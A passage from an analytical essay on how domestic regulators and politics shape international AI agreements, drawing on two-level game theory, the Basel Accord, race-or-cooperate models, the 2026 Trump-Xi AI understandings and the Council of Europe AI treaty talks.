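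Mayer (1992), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, criticised Putnam for concentrating on the size of win-sets and neglecting their location. He also doubted that a larger set of possible deals always makes agreement more likely. Each side may hold out for the deal it likes best when many are possible, but if only a few are possible and both sides know which, they gain little by holding out and may agree quickly. In the example, the strict law leaves A and B with 35 points to argue over, which could take longer than arguing over 20.

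Putnam's claim holds when everything else stays the same. If a country's win-set gains some agreements and loses none, its overlap with another country's win-set can't shrink. Laws seldom change a win-set this way, because a law that makes strict agreements acceptable usually makes lax ones unacceptable.

### A country that disagrees about AI

A regulator might also settle a domestic argument about AI, but this would not necessarily help a negotiator. In Putnam's example of 100 voters, the divided country could ratify more deals than the united one.

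Suppose 45 members of a 100-member legislature want an agreement that caps training and would reject one that only shares test results, because they think it would give companies an excuse to continue training. Another 45 want to share test results and would reject a cap, and the last ten would accept either. Each deal would get 55 votes, so the negotiator could offer whichever one the foreign government preferred.

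Suppose a respected AI regulator persuades the second group that only a cap is worth having. The cap would then pass unanimously, but shared testing would get only ten votes. If the foreign government would never accept a cap, the regulator has eliminated the only possible deal by winning support at home. Putnam similarly points out that giving negotiators binding instructions before talks begin can exclude deals that both countries would have ratified.

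But the advantage of division depends on the voting rule. If ratification required two thirds, as it does for treaties in the US Senate, both deals would fail in the divided legislature, while the united legislature could still approve the cap. For both deals to get 67 votes, at least 34 of the 100 members would have to accept either deal. A divided country is therefore more likely to be a flexible partner if it can ratify by a simple majority.

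Putnam expects public attention to draw in groups to this argument who worry less about the talks failing, which shrinks the win-set. He thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations. AI was a prominent issue in the American midterm elections of 2026, so negotiators may now have less room than they would have had when fewer voters were paying attention.

### When limits at home help a negotiator

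Schelling's argument that a negotiator can gain from having less freedom is known as the Schelling conjecture. Political scientists have built mathematical models to find out when it holds. Most are simple models in which two sides divide a fixed benefit or choose a point on a line. These models can't predict the outcome of AI talks, but they show which assumptions the conjecture needs.

The effect of domestic limits depends partly on what the negotiators know. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, distinguished uncertainty at home from uncertainty abroad. If only the foreign side is unsure what a country will ratify, domestic limits may or may not bring better terms, but they don't endanger ratification, because the country's negotiator knows the limits and can refuse to sign a deal that would fail. If people at home are unsure as well, a signed agreement can fail,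 although the negotiator may still do better on average with the limits than without them.

For example, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that A's legislature will accept limits up to 60, and a 40 percent chance that it will accept nothing above 45. B gains one unit for each point above 40. If B asks for 45, it is sure to gain 5. If it asks for 60, it has a 60 percent chance of gaining 20, for an average gain of 12, so it does better by asking for 60. If A's negotiator doesn't know the legislature's limit either and signs, there is a 40 percent chance that the legislature will reject the agreement. A negotiator who knew that the limit was 45 would have refused, and the talks could have continued.

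An expert regulator could reduce this kind of uncertainty by telling negotiators what inspectors can measure and what companies can comply with. It could also inform legislators before they vote. In *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, Milner and Rosendorff (1996) modeled trade talks and found that agreement is more likely when lobbies give Congress information about a treaty. Their model concerned interest groups, but an agency with technical expertise might have the same effect if legislators trusted it.

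The effect also depends on how far the negotiator and the ratifiers disagree. *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) models a government that needs its legislature to approve a trade agreement. It assumes that the two governments would choose the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. In the running example, if A's gain from a limit *x* is 60 − *x* and B's is *x* − 40, the product (60 − *x*)(*x* − 40) is largest at 50, which is also the result of splitting the difference.

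In this model, a trade agreement becomes more protectionist as the executive and the legislature move further apart. The Schelling conjecture holds only if the legislature is not too hawkish. But when there is an election and the executive can't predict exactly what the legislature will accept, greater division makes ratification more likely to fail and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign government. By this reasoning, the months before the 2026 midterms would have been a bad time to negotiate an AI treaty that needed a vote in Congress.

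The result may depend on the bargaining rule. In *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, Butler (2004) argued that we should expect some compromise in such negotiations, and that Milner and Rosendorff ruled it out by combining the Nash solution with linear assumptions.

Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, found that a negotiator can gain by giving someone else a veto, even someone with rather different preferences, partly because the foreign government learns something about what the negotiator really wants. If the foreign government is unsure of the negotiator's preferences, the negotiator will refuse a veto only to someone with extreme views. A president might therefore gain by promising that no AI agreement would take effect until the national testing agency had certified that it could verify compliance. The promise would be less attractive if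 the agency's leaders opposed nearly any agreement.

The conjecture becomes less reliable when both countries have domestic limits. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that a side with tight limits gets a better deal than it would if neither side had any, provided the other side's limits are only loose or moderate. But if the two sides are unsure of each other's limits, the opposite can happen. Both can also lose by taking too long to agree. Delay could be especially harmful in AI, since companies would keep training more capable models while the negotiators tested each other's claims.

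In most earlier models, whoever ratifies the deal can only accept it or end the talks. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, let the ratifier reject an offer and wait for a better one, which makes patience valuable. In one example, two negotiators divide a dollar, and each values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. The negotiator who makes the first offer gives the other about 47 cents. If the other negotiator needs approval from a ratifier who shares slightly in that side's gains and values next round's dollar at 99 cents, the offer rises to about 91 cents by Humphreys's formula.

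A regulator whose leaders don't face elections might be this patient. But Humphreys assumes that having no agreement is the worst outcome for everyone, including the ratifier, so the model would not fit a regulator that was happy to keep its own national rules.

Patience can also hurt both governments. In another of Humphreys's examples, the parties negotiate over two issues, each measured from 0 to 1. For AI, these could be inspections and a limit on training. One government wants a training limit of 1, the reluctant one wants 0, and neither wants inspections. A regulator who must approve the deal wants 1 on both issues. Without the regulator, the reluctant government would propose 0 on both and the other would accept. That outcome would be worth 10 to the reluctant government and 9 to its partner.

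To satisfy the regulator, the reluctant government proposes a limit of 0.13 and inspections of 0.42. It concedes more on inspections because it minds them less than a limit, although its partner minds them much more. The agreement is worth 9.7 and 8.3 to the two governments, so both are worse off by their own standards. People who think verification is important might still prefer it. Humphreys gets this result only by assuming two very impatient governments and a very patient ratifier. Humphreys also finds that the Schelling conjecture usually holds when failure hurts everyone.

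Most of these models also take the no-agreement outcome as given, but it can depend on who makes policy if the talks fail. *Political Regimes and International Trade* (Dai 2002) responds to a model in which the executive sets trade barriers in an autocracy and the legislature has the final say in a democracy. It argues that the model's conclusions about democracy depend on what those decision makers want. AI companies that expected a strict regulator to write the rules if talks failed would accept a stricter agreement than companies that expected no rules.

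### Leaders rarely tie their own hands

If limits can improve a negotiator's terms, a government might create a strict AI regulator partly as a bargaining tool. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven studies of real negotiations on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. In the concluding chapter, however, Peter Evans found that leaders seldom tied their own hands deliberately and that it seldom worked when they tried.

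Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, argued that leaders usually prefer to "cut slack", or loosen the limits on them at home. International negotiations can help them do this because governments control the agenda and know more about the talks than their parliaments do.

They can also buy off opponents. During the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, the European Community considered concessions to the United States on prunes. As Mayer recounts, a European official visited the French growers and arranged benefits equal to what they would lose. A government could similarly offer AI developers subsidised computing power or public contracts in return for accepting a limit on training.

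Some evidence does support Schelling. In experiments by Mayer and the negotiation scholar David Lax, people representing a divided party could use its internal disagreements to get more from the other side. But the other side couldn't see any of the internal discussions, and Mayer suspected that the tactic would have worked less well if it could. In the model in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining* (Tarar 2005), nationally elected presidents also benefit from domestic limits.

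Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, rejects the idea when it is applied to threats of war. He argues that states prefer to keep the option of backing down, because a threat they couldn't withdraw might drag them into a catastrophic war. This is only indirect evidence about agreements, because a government that can't retreat from a negotiating position usually risks losing a deal, which is much less frightening than a war.

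Where tied hands helped negotiators in the past, leaders had mostly inherited the limits. President Carter inherited the rule that 67 senators had to approve the Panama Canal treaties, and the Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour without the European Commission asking it to. Existing AI regulators and laws could give negotiators similar leverage, but there is much less reason to expect a leader to create a powerful regulator to get it.

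### Why bank regulators wanted the Basel Accord

Regulators sometimes want an international agreement because of pressure at home. The political scientist David Andrew Singer studied this in *Capital Rules* (2004) and the book *Regulating Capital* (2007). His main case is the Basel Accord of 1988, which set a common minimum level of capital for international banks. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

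Bank regulators had to worry about both safety and competitiveness. If they required too little capital, banks might fail and legislators would blame the regulators. If they required too much, domestic banks would lose business to foreign banks with looser rules, and the banks would complain to legislators. Singer uses Putnam's term "win-set" for the range of rules that would avoid both problems.

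Suppose banks need capital of at least 6 percent to be safe but can hold no more than 7 percent and stay competitive. The regulator can choose anything in between. If legislators insist on 8 percent after a financial crisis, no national rule can both satisfy them and keep banks competitive. But if foreign regulators also agree to 8 percent, the regulator can adopt it without putting domestic banks at a disadvantage.

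American regulators faced this kind of pressure in the 1980s. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it couldn't pay its debts on time, and the largest American banks had lent Latin America more than their entire capital. In 1983 Congress told regulators to make banks hold adequate capital and encouraged the government to seek stronger standards abroad. In 1984 the authorities had to rescue Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks. Japanese banks were also expanding quickly with less capital than their American rivals.

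In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint proposal for bank capital standards. Foreign banks wanted to operate in New York and London, so other countries had reason to take the proposal seriously. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, whose members were central banks and regulators from twelve countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of their unrealised gains on shares towards part of the requirement.

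The accord needed no treaty vote because American regulators carried it out through their own rules, under legal authority they already had. They also had the expertise to negotiate over risk weights and enough autonomy to commit to a common standard. Demands for stricter rules gave them a reason to negotiate, and these other kinds of strength allowed them to reach an agreement and carry it out.

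Singer contrasts this with securities regulators' attempt to agree on capital standards for investment firms, which collapsed in the early 1990s after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opposed the proposal. The SEC was also powerful and expert, but it didn't face the same pressure from failing firms and foreign competition. If Singer is right, regulators seek international agreements when they run out of domestic options, and strength alone doesn't give them a reason to.

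The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors explained the Basel Accord differently, arguing in 1998 that American politicians wanted to shift some of the cost of stricter regulation onto Japanese banks. They saw the accord more as a use of American market power than as a solution to a shared problem. Their explanation is partly compatible with Singer's, since regulators who wanted a common standard still needed a way to persuade Japan.

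An AI regulator could face similar pressure if a serious accident led to demands for stricter rules while domestic developers feared losing to foreign rivals. The regulator would need to be responsible for both safety and competitiveness, or at least answer to politicians who cared about both. CAISI, the American testing agency, sets no binding rules for developers, so companies have little reason to ask it to negotiate the same rules abroad. The European Commission enforces binding rules, but it can also respond to pressure by weakening them, as when it proposed postponing parts of the AI Act instead of trying to persuade other countries to adopt them.

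Bank capital was also an obscure subject. Putnam thought fewer domestic groups took part in arguments over international monetary policy than over trade, partly because monetary issues were harder to follow. This left more room for officials. AI testing standards may be obscure enough for regulators to settle among themselves, but a limit on training would attract politicians, companies and voters.

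### What each kind of strength might do to an AI deal

Governments demand more from a partner that might fail to keep its commitments, so regulatory capacity can improve both a country's terms and the chance of agreement. The other kinds of strength can affect these two outcomes differently.

The predictions below are inferences from the theory and from cases outside AI. Nobody has tested them on AI agreements, and each assumes that the other three kinds of strength stay the same.

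| Kind of strength | Chance of a deal | Terms for the country | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | Higher, if the powers match what the deal requires | Better, because partners demand less for the risk of non-delivery | Higher, because involuntary defection is less likely; a government can still change its mind |
| **Ability to monitor and enforce** | Higher for deals that need checking; lower if the country feels safe enough alone | Better, because its promises are more credible and it can more easily refuse | Higher, if partners can check the evidence for themselves |
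| **Stringency** | Higher if the rules move the win-set towards the partner's; lower if they move it away | Closer to the country's own rules, if there is a deal at all | Higher if companies want rivals bound too; lower if they try to repeal the rules |
| **Autonomy** | Higher, if the officials want a deal | Worse, because they can't plead domestic opposition | Uncertain: officials can carry the deal out quickly, but their successors can leave as easily |

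The prediction about monitoring and enforcement is the least certain, because a regulator's skill at these tasks can make a promise credible but can also make an agreement seem less necessary. For a limit on AI training, credibility probably matters more.

Real governments combine these kinds of strength in different ways. The EU has legal authority and fairly demanding rules, but the Commission has little autonomy from the member states, Parliament and the Court. The table suggests that the EU would be slow to agree and would insist on terms close to the AI Act, but would probably keep any deal it made. China's leaders have more autonomy and could approve an agreement quickly, but other governments would want evidence that provincial officials were carrying it out and that the leaders wouldn't reverse it.

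An American president can make non-binding agreements freely but has no general power to limit AI training. This combination favours modest agreements, such as the incident channel with China. Giving a federal regulator power to limit training would make a stricter promise more credible, but it would not make the president want to offer one.

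## The case that power and security interests decide, not regulators

Regulators may have little influence on whether a president wants to offer a strict promise on AI. On one view of international politics, governments reach an agreement when the most powerful of them see an advantage in it, and regulators then carry out what the leaders decided. If so, a strong AI regulator would affect how well an agreement worked but would seldom determine whether governments reached one.

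### Drezner's great powers

The political scientist Daniel Drezner defended a version of this view in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), a book about how countries come to share rules on subjects such as finance, food and the internet. He defined great powers mainly by the size of their domestic markets, and thought only the United States and the European Union qualified. Other countries need access to those markets, so they usually adapt when the two agree on a rule. Drezner didn't think international organisations or campaign groups could make a global rule work when the two disagreed.

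The result also depends on how far the great powers' interests differ from those of other countries.

| | Great powers agree with each other | Great powers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Other countries want much the same** | Harmonised standards, which nearly everyone adopts | Rival standards, with each great power recruiting followers |
| **Other countries want something else** | Club standards, which the great powers write in small groups and press on the rest | Sham standards, which governments endorse but don't enforce |

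Drezner's example of club standards is finance. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, rich countries worked out codes of good practice in small forums they controlled, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank encouraged poorer countries to follow them. His example of rival standards is genetically modified food, where the United States and the EU each tried to win other countries over to its approach.

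Domestic regulation still matters in this theory, but at an early stage, when it helps determine what a great power wants. Changing established rules burdens companies and voters, so each government would prefer the rest of the world to adopt its own. Whether a great power gets what it wants then depends on its relative power. In Putnam's model, by contrast, people at home can still wreck a deal after the governments have made it.

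Market size is a less reliable guide to power over AI, because the EU has a large market but few developers of the most capable models. The United States and China are the great powers when it comes to limiting training, and both see AI as a matter of security as well as commerce.

### The decision to race or cooperate

Some researchers simplify further and treat each country as a single decision maker. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study tamper-resistant devices that would let governments prove how they were using their AI chips, or would block forbidden uses. An appendix models two countries that have agreed to limit AI development, where each can comply or secretly cheat. Once one catches the other cheating, it also abandons the limits and both race to develop AI.

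The model gives staying in the agreement a value of 1. Winning the race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. The expected value of cheating is *U* × (1 − *d*) × *w*, where *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first country to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable if this value is less than 1 for both countries.

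Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *U* and 10 percent for *d*. With those values, the agreement holds as long as the first country to cheat has less than about a 74 percent chance of winning. Fast detection would keep that chance near 50 percent, because the other country could respond before the cheater gained much of a lead.

Both numbers are informed guesses. If *U* were near 1, countries would be mostly content with what they had, while a value between 2 and 10 would mean they valued extra territory and resources about as much as those they already held. The 10 percent draws on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. Respondents were estimating the overall risk, and an uncontrolled race would presumably be more dangerous.

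A country deciding whether to join faces much the same calculation, except that one side may start with a lead. The table applies the formula to a country in different positions.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning | Expected value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 50% | 0.68 | Join |
| 1.5 | 10% | 80% | 1.08 | Race |
| 1.5 | 20% | 80% | 0.96 | Join |
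| 2 | 10% | 80% | 1.44 | Race |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 0.96 | Join |

Aarne and Petrie think even a country with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might join the agreement. With their example values it would narrowly refuse, as the second row shows, but it would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent. The other country could also offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leading country. It would have good reason to, since its expected value from racing would be only 0.27.

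The paper mistakenly gives the level of risk needed to deter everyone as 1/*U*, but its own formula implies 1 − 1/*U*. A country that is certain to win has a *w* of 1, so it cooperates only if *U* × (1 − *d*) is below 1. If winning is worth 1.5, a risk above 33 percent is enough, but the printed threshold is 67 percent. If winning is worth 3, the risk must exceed 67 percent, but the printed threshold is 33 percent, which makes cooperation look much easier than it is.

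This model doesn't include a regulator, but a regulator could change its numbers. Inspectors who found violations sooner would reduce the advantage of cheating first, which would help an agreement last. A regulator that made racing safer could have the opposite effect. If American rules cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent, the leader's expected value from racing would rise from 0.96 to 1.08, and the leader would no longer want the agreement. This is another way a regulator could make failed negotiations less frightening, although American rules could do little about the risk from China's side of the race.

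The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic, because governments would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Correcting this assumption would make racing somewhat more attractive.

Putnam would object that a country doesn't have one estimate of these numbers. A president might put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent while many senators put it at 20 percent, so whether the country joined an agreement would depend on whose consent it needed. The single-actor model works best when one person's estimate decides the outcome.

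### An agreement that a leading state could leave

A government might be more willing to join an agreement if it knew how it could leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, signed by China and the members of NATO. It assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. It also assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply is to avoid the damage to a country's reputation if others catch it cheating.

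The paper surveys earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds that none lists conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. For AI, it recommends a fixed term and a new organisation, founded at the start, that would specify at the end of the term what had to be true before development could safely continue. A fixed term alone would be simpler, but companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the time preparing to race.

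Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. This clause is meant for cases where a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond. A long notice period might deter a cautious leading country from joining, but a short one gives the other members less protection if that country decides it can win.

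On this account, governments will more readily accept some loss of sovereignty if they fear AI more. The paper notes that countries accepted nuclear inspections, which were unprecedented at the time, because they considered nuclear war an unacceptable risk. It assumes that the members of an AI agreement would be about as worried about AI as governments were about nuclear war in the 1960s. President Trump showed no such worry in his talks with Xi Jinping in 2026.

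### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Their May summit in Beijing led to a "Board of Trade" to choose goods on which both countries would cut tariffs.

On 24 September, as his second summit with Xi began at the White House, Trump said AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quoted Bloomberg. He added that China's position was the same. But Xi used the summit to call for AI safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

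Late the next day the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but China's foreign ministry still called the new forum an AI dialogue.

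The AI channel was part of a wider effort to avoid crises. ABC News reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on contact between working-level officials might make the relationship more durable.

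Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The plans included no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert. The two governments had promised a session of the dialogue in November but had not announced a date, and it is unclear whether the session took place.

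On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips for China. The new rules also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers could rent computing power.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least "minimum guardrails" for AI would be good but hadn't discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it, a position that Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted with Xi's.

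Bessent announced a more specific result in an interview on 20 November, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But he first described the scope as "any military decisions" and later as major military operations. An AI system that chose targets for a small drone strike might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

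Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How much of this power explains

These talks are evidence against the view that governments need strong AI regulators before they can reach any agreement. American testing was still voluntary and the president had publicly opposed strong regulation, yet the two leaders reached several understandings in two months, none of which needed a vote in Congress.

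The two governments' positions also look much as Aarne and Petrie's model would predict. The country that is behind has more to gain from limits than the country that is ahead. Xi, whose country is behind, asked for more coordination. The Straits Times reported that Trump resisted because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chip controls also fit the model, since they improve America's chance of winning and so make an agreement less attractive to Washington.

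But the United States was also ahead in AI under President Biden. His administration helped to found the international network of testing institutes, while Trump's rejected global governance of AI. The American lead can't explain this change in policy by itself, and much of it must be due to who was president and what his supporters wanted.

Chip policy changed less. In 2022, Biden introduced broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Trump kept many of them, although China could buy the Nvidia H200 under licence. The desire to stay ahead of China seems to survive a change of government better than the willingness to cooperate on testing. That supports the power explanation more for chips than for safety.

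Even within the administration, officials differed over chip policy. Bessent had publicly described differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the restrictions, then played them down after Shenzhen. He said everyone in the administration would follow Trump's instructions. If so, the American position on chips depended largely on Trump, which makes a single-actor model useful for predicting his decisions but less useful for predicting those of Congress or a later president.

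### Shallow and deep agreements

The understandings also required very little of either country. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom explained why this matters in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They were responding to scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that countries usually keep their international promises even when they are unlikely to be punished for breaking them. The Chayeses attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, limited capacity or the time it takes to change policy, so they recommended relying more on helping governments comply than on threatening them.

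Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was high, but thought this might be only because governments choose easy promises. They judged an agreement by its depth, or how far it moves countries from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each country more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. Perfect compliance with shallow agreements is therefore little evidence of whether deep ones would survive without enforcement.

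A simple example with invented numbers shows the effect. Two countries each restrict AI training by an amount *x*. Each gains 10*x* from the other's restraint and loses *x*² from its own, so a limit of 5 would be best for both, with a net gain of 25 each. But a country that secretly ignored that limit would also avoid its own loss of 25. If the only penalty for cheating is damage to its reputation worth 4, the strictest limit that both would keep is 2, because cheating on it would avoid a loss of 4, which is no more than the penalty. Both countries would then comply fully, but each would gain only 16 instead of 25.

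*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that a cap on training would rely mainly on reputation. Such a cap could fail if the rewards of winning are so large that a government accepts the damage to its reputation. Reputation may be enough to support a channel for reporting incidents, because a government gains much less by failing to report an incident than by secretly training a better model.

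The Trump-Xi understandings look shallow by this test. The incident channel creates almost no duty that a government could violate, since nobody has published a definition of a serious incident. The promise about military decisions may not have changed much, at least for the United States, because a 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, already called for human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. Bessent spoke of exchanging good practice on testing before release, but that obliges neither country to test anything.

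A shallow agreement can still be useful. A warning sent through an agreed channel between governments might stop one of them from mistaking a malfunctioning AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack. The economist's notion of depth doesn't capture this benefit, because a phone call may require very little of a government and still prevent a war.

Shallow agreements sometimes lead to deeper ones, too. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries agreed to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals that damaged it. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase out the main chemicals. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. The hotline probably didn't cause the test ban, since the Cuban missile crisis had made both governments more interested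 in reducing the danger. A serious AI incident might have the same effect on Washington and Beijing, and an existing dialogue would give them somewhere to start.

### What a deep AI agreement would need

The partial test ban was unusually easy to verify, because each side could detect most of the forbidden tests from outside the other's territory. A secret training run would be harder to find, so a deep AI agreement would need verification arrangements that the Trump-Xi understandings lack.

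| | The 2026 understandings | A binding limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| What governments promise | To talk, send warnings and keep humans involved in military decisions | To keep training below a defined limit |
| What they disclose | Incidents that they consider serious | Where their chip factories, advanced chips and data centres are |
| How others check | No method announced | Monitored chip production, inspections and intelligence |
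| What follows a violation | Nothing announced | Penalties, or an end to everyone's restraint |
| How it ends | Either leader can stop cooperating | Agreed conditions or formal notice |

Aarne and Petrie describe the checking in most detail. Representatives of each main group of countries would watch the factories that made the control devices, using cameras and restrictions on who could enter. Inspectors might examine one finished device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have about a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of them, so they would need other safeguards too. Governments would also have to account for powerful chips made without the devices, and intelligence agencies would look for secret data centres.

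Governments could then use the devices in two ways, and each could make an agreement unstable. If the devices only reported how a country was using its chips, other countries could discover a violation quickly but couldn't prevent it. Every country would still own many unrestricted chips, so a very fast race could begin if the agreement collapsed. If the devices blocked forbidden training, cheating would be harder, but a country that found a way around the block could pull ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

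Someone would also have to update those rules as the technology changed. In one version of the plan, the chips would stop working unless the major powers approved an update before the old rules expired. Any of those powers could then demand concessions by threatening to withhold approval. Letting a single government extend the old rules would remove that threat, but that government could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping some of its own data centres on the old ones.

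A country that accepted such a system would be giving its main rival some control over its most valuable computers. No regulator could make that decision for a president, so leaders would probably have to take the first step, as the power explanation implies. But they would then depend on regulators far more than they did in Shenzhen, because national authorities would have to make companies register their chips and admit inspectors.

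## How domestic law shaped the Council of Europe's AI treaty

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. They wrote it between 2022 and 2024 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it sets no binding limit on training. Some of the governments were working on AI laws at home and others were not, so the talks give some idea of what domestic law lets a negotiator offer.

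The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. It is separate from the EU and from the Council of the EU, where EU ministers meet. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the treaty talks as observers without a vote, and the European Commission negotiated for all 27 EU countries. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the talks from documents and seven anonymous interviews, including one with a Commission representative.

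### Waiting for the AI Act

The EU was still writing its AI Act when the treaty talks began, and the two texts then moved forward almost together.

| Date | AI Act | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | |
| June 2022 | | Council of Europe ministers order a binding text |
| August 2022 | | Commission asks for a mandate to negotiate |
| November 2022 | | EU ministers grant the mandate |
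| December 2022 | EU ministers agree on their version | |
| Spring 2023 | | Serious negotiations begin |
| December 2023 | EU institutions reach a political deal | New draft still contains rival options |
| March 2024 | Parliament adopts the Act | Negotiators finish the text |
| May 2024 | EU ministers give final approval | Council of Europe ministers adopt the treaty |

The Council of Europe's ministers had told the negotiators to "proceed speedily", according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)414* (2022). But the Commission could not speak for the EU without a mandate, and Hoxtell found that Commission officials "purposefully slowed" the talks until they had a mandate. One of the two interviewees behind this finding represented the Commission itself.

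A second delay followed. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the committee had cancelled the September 2023 meeting where it was to endorse the final text, and now expected to finish in March or April 2024. Euractiv called the new timetable "fully aligned with the AI Act". The need for a mandate can't explain this delay, because the Commission already had one. The AI Act probably explains it, but the only evidence is a press report and the matching dates.

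The AI Act's influence on the EU's position is clearer. Before ministers granted the mandate, a paper from the Council of the EU (2022) argued that the treaty should leave out national security, which its first draft covered, because the AI Act excluded it. The Act was still a bill at that point. The Commission's original proposal had excluded military uses without mentioning national security, and ministers were still working on the wider exclusion.

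The delays support the view that domestic regulation makes agreements harder to reach, since the second alone lasted about six months. But they also let the Commission learn what the EU could accept before agreeing to anything, which made a later failure to ratify less likely.

### Private companies

Negotiators argued most about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies working on their behalf. Hoxtell attributes this position to domestic law. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, but it had already given the president authority over federal agencies and their contractors. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied largely to the same agencies. American negotiators therefore offered commitments the president already had the authority to carry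 out, as they had with the mercury treaty.

The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan supported the American position, though their domestic AI policies differed. The British government had published a plan in March 2023 that asked existing regulators to apply five principles and proposed no new AI statute. Japan relied on voluntary guidelines for business. Canada had a bill that would have put duties on companies with "high-impact" AI systems, but its parliament had not passed it.

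For these three governments, the lack of an AI law looks more like a choice than a limit on what they could ratify. The British government had a comfortable majority in the House of Commons and could probably have passed one. Canada's government was trying to regulate companies at home while helping to keep them out of the treaty.

The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, as the AI Act does. It later offered an opt-out that would let a country declare an exemption for its companies. The United States proposed an opt-in, so the treaty would cover a country's companies only if that country chose to include them. The table shows how each side responded to the main designs.

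| Design | What a country must do about companies | United States | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Apply the treaty to them | Rejected | Preferred |
| Opt-out | Apply the treaty unless it declares an exemption | Rejected | Offered |
| Final text | Address the risks and declare how | Accepted | Accepted |
| Opt-in | Nothing, unless it chooses to include them | Proposed | Opposed |

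Either an opt-in or an opt-out would have let the United States leave its companies out. With an opt-out, however, the government would have had to exempt them publicly from a human rights treaty, an embarrassment that Euractiv thought the opt-in would spare it. The lack of a federal AI law therefore explains why American negotiators rejected full coverage, but not why they rejected the opt-out.

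Three American technology groups also wrote to the secretary of state, asking him not to support binding duties on companies, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. They warned against surrendering regulatory authority to an unelected European body.

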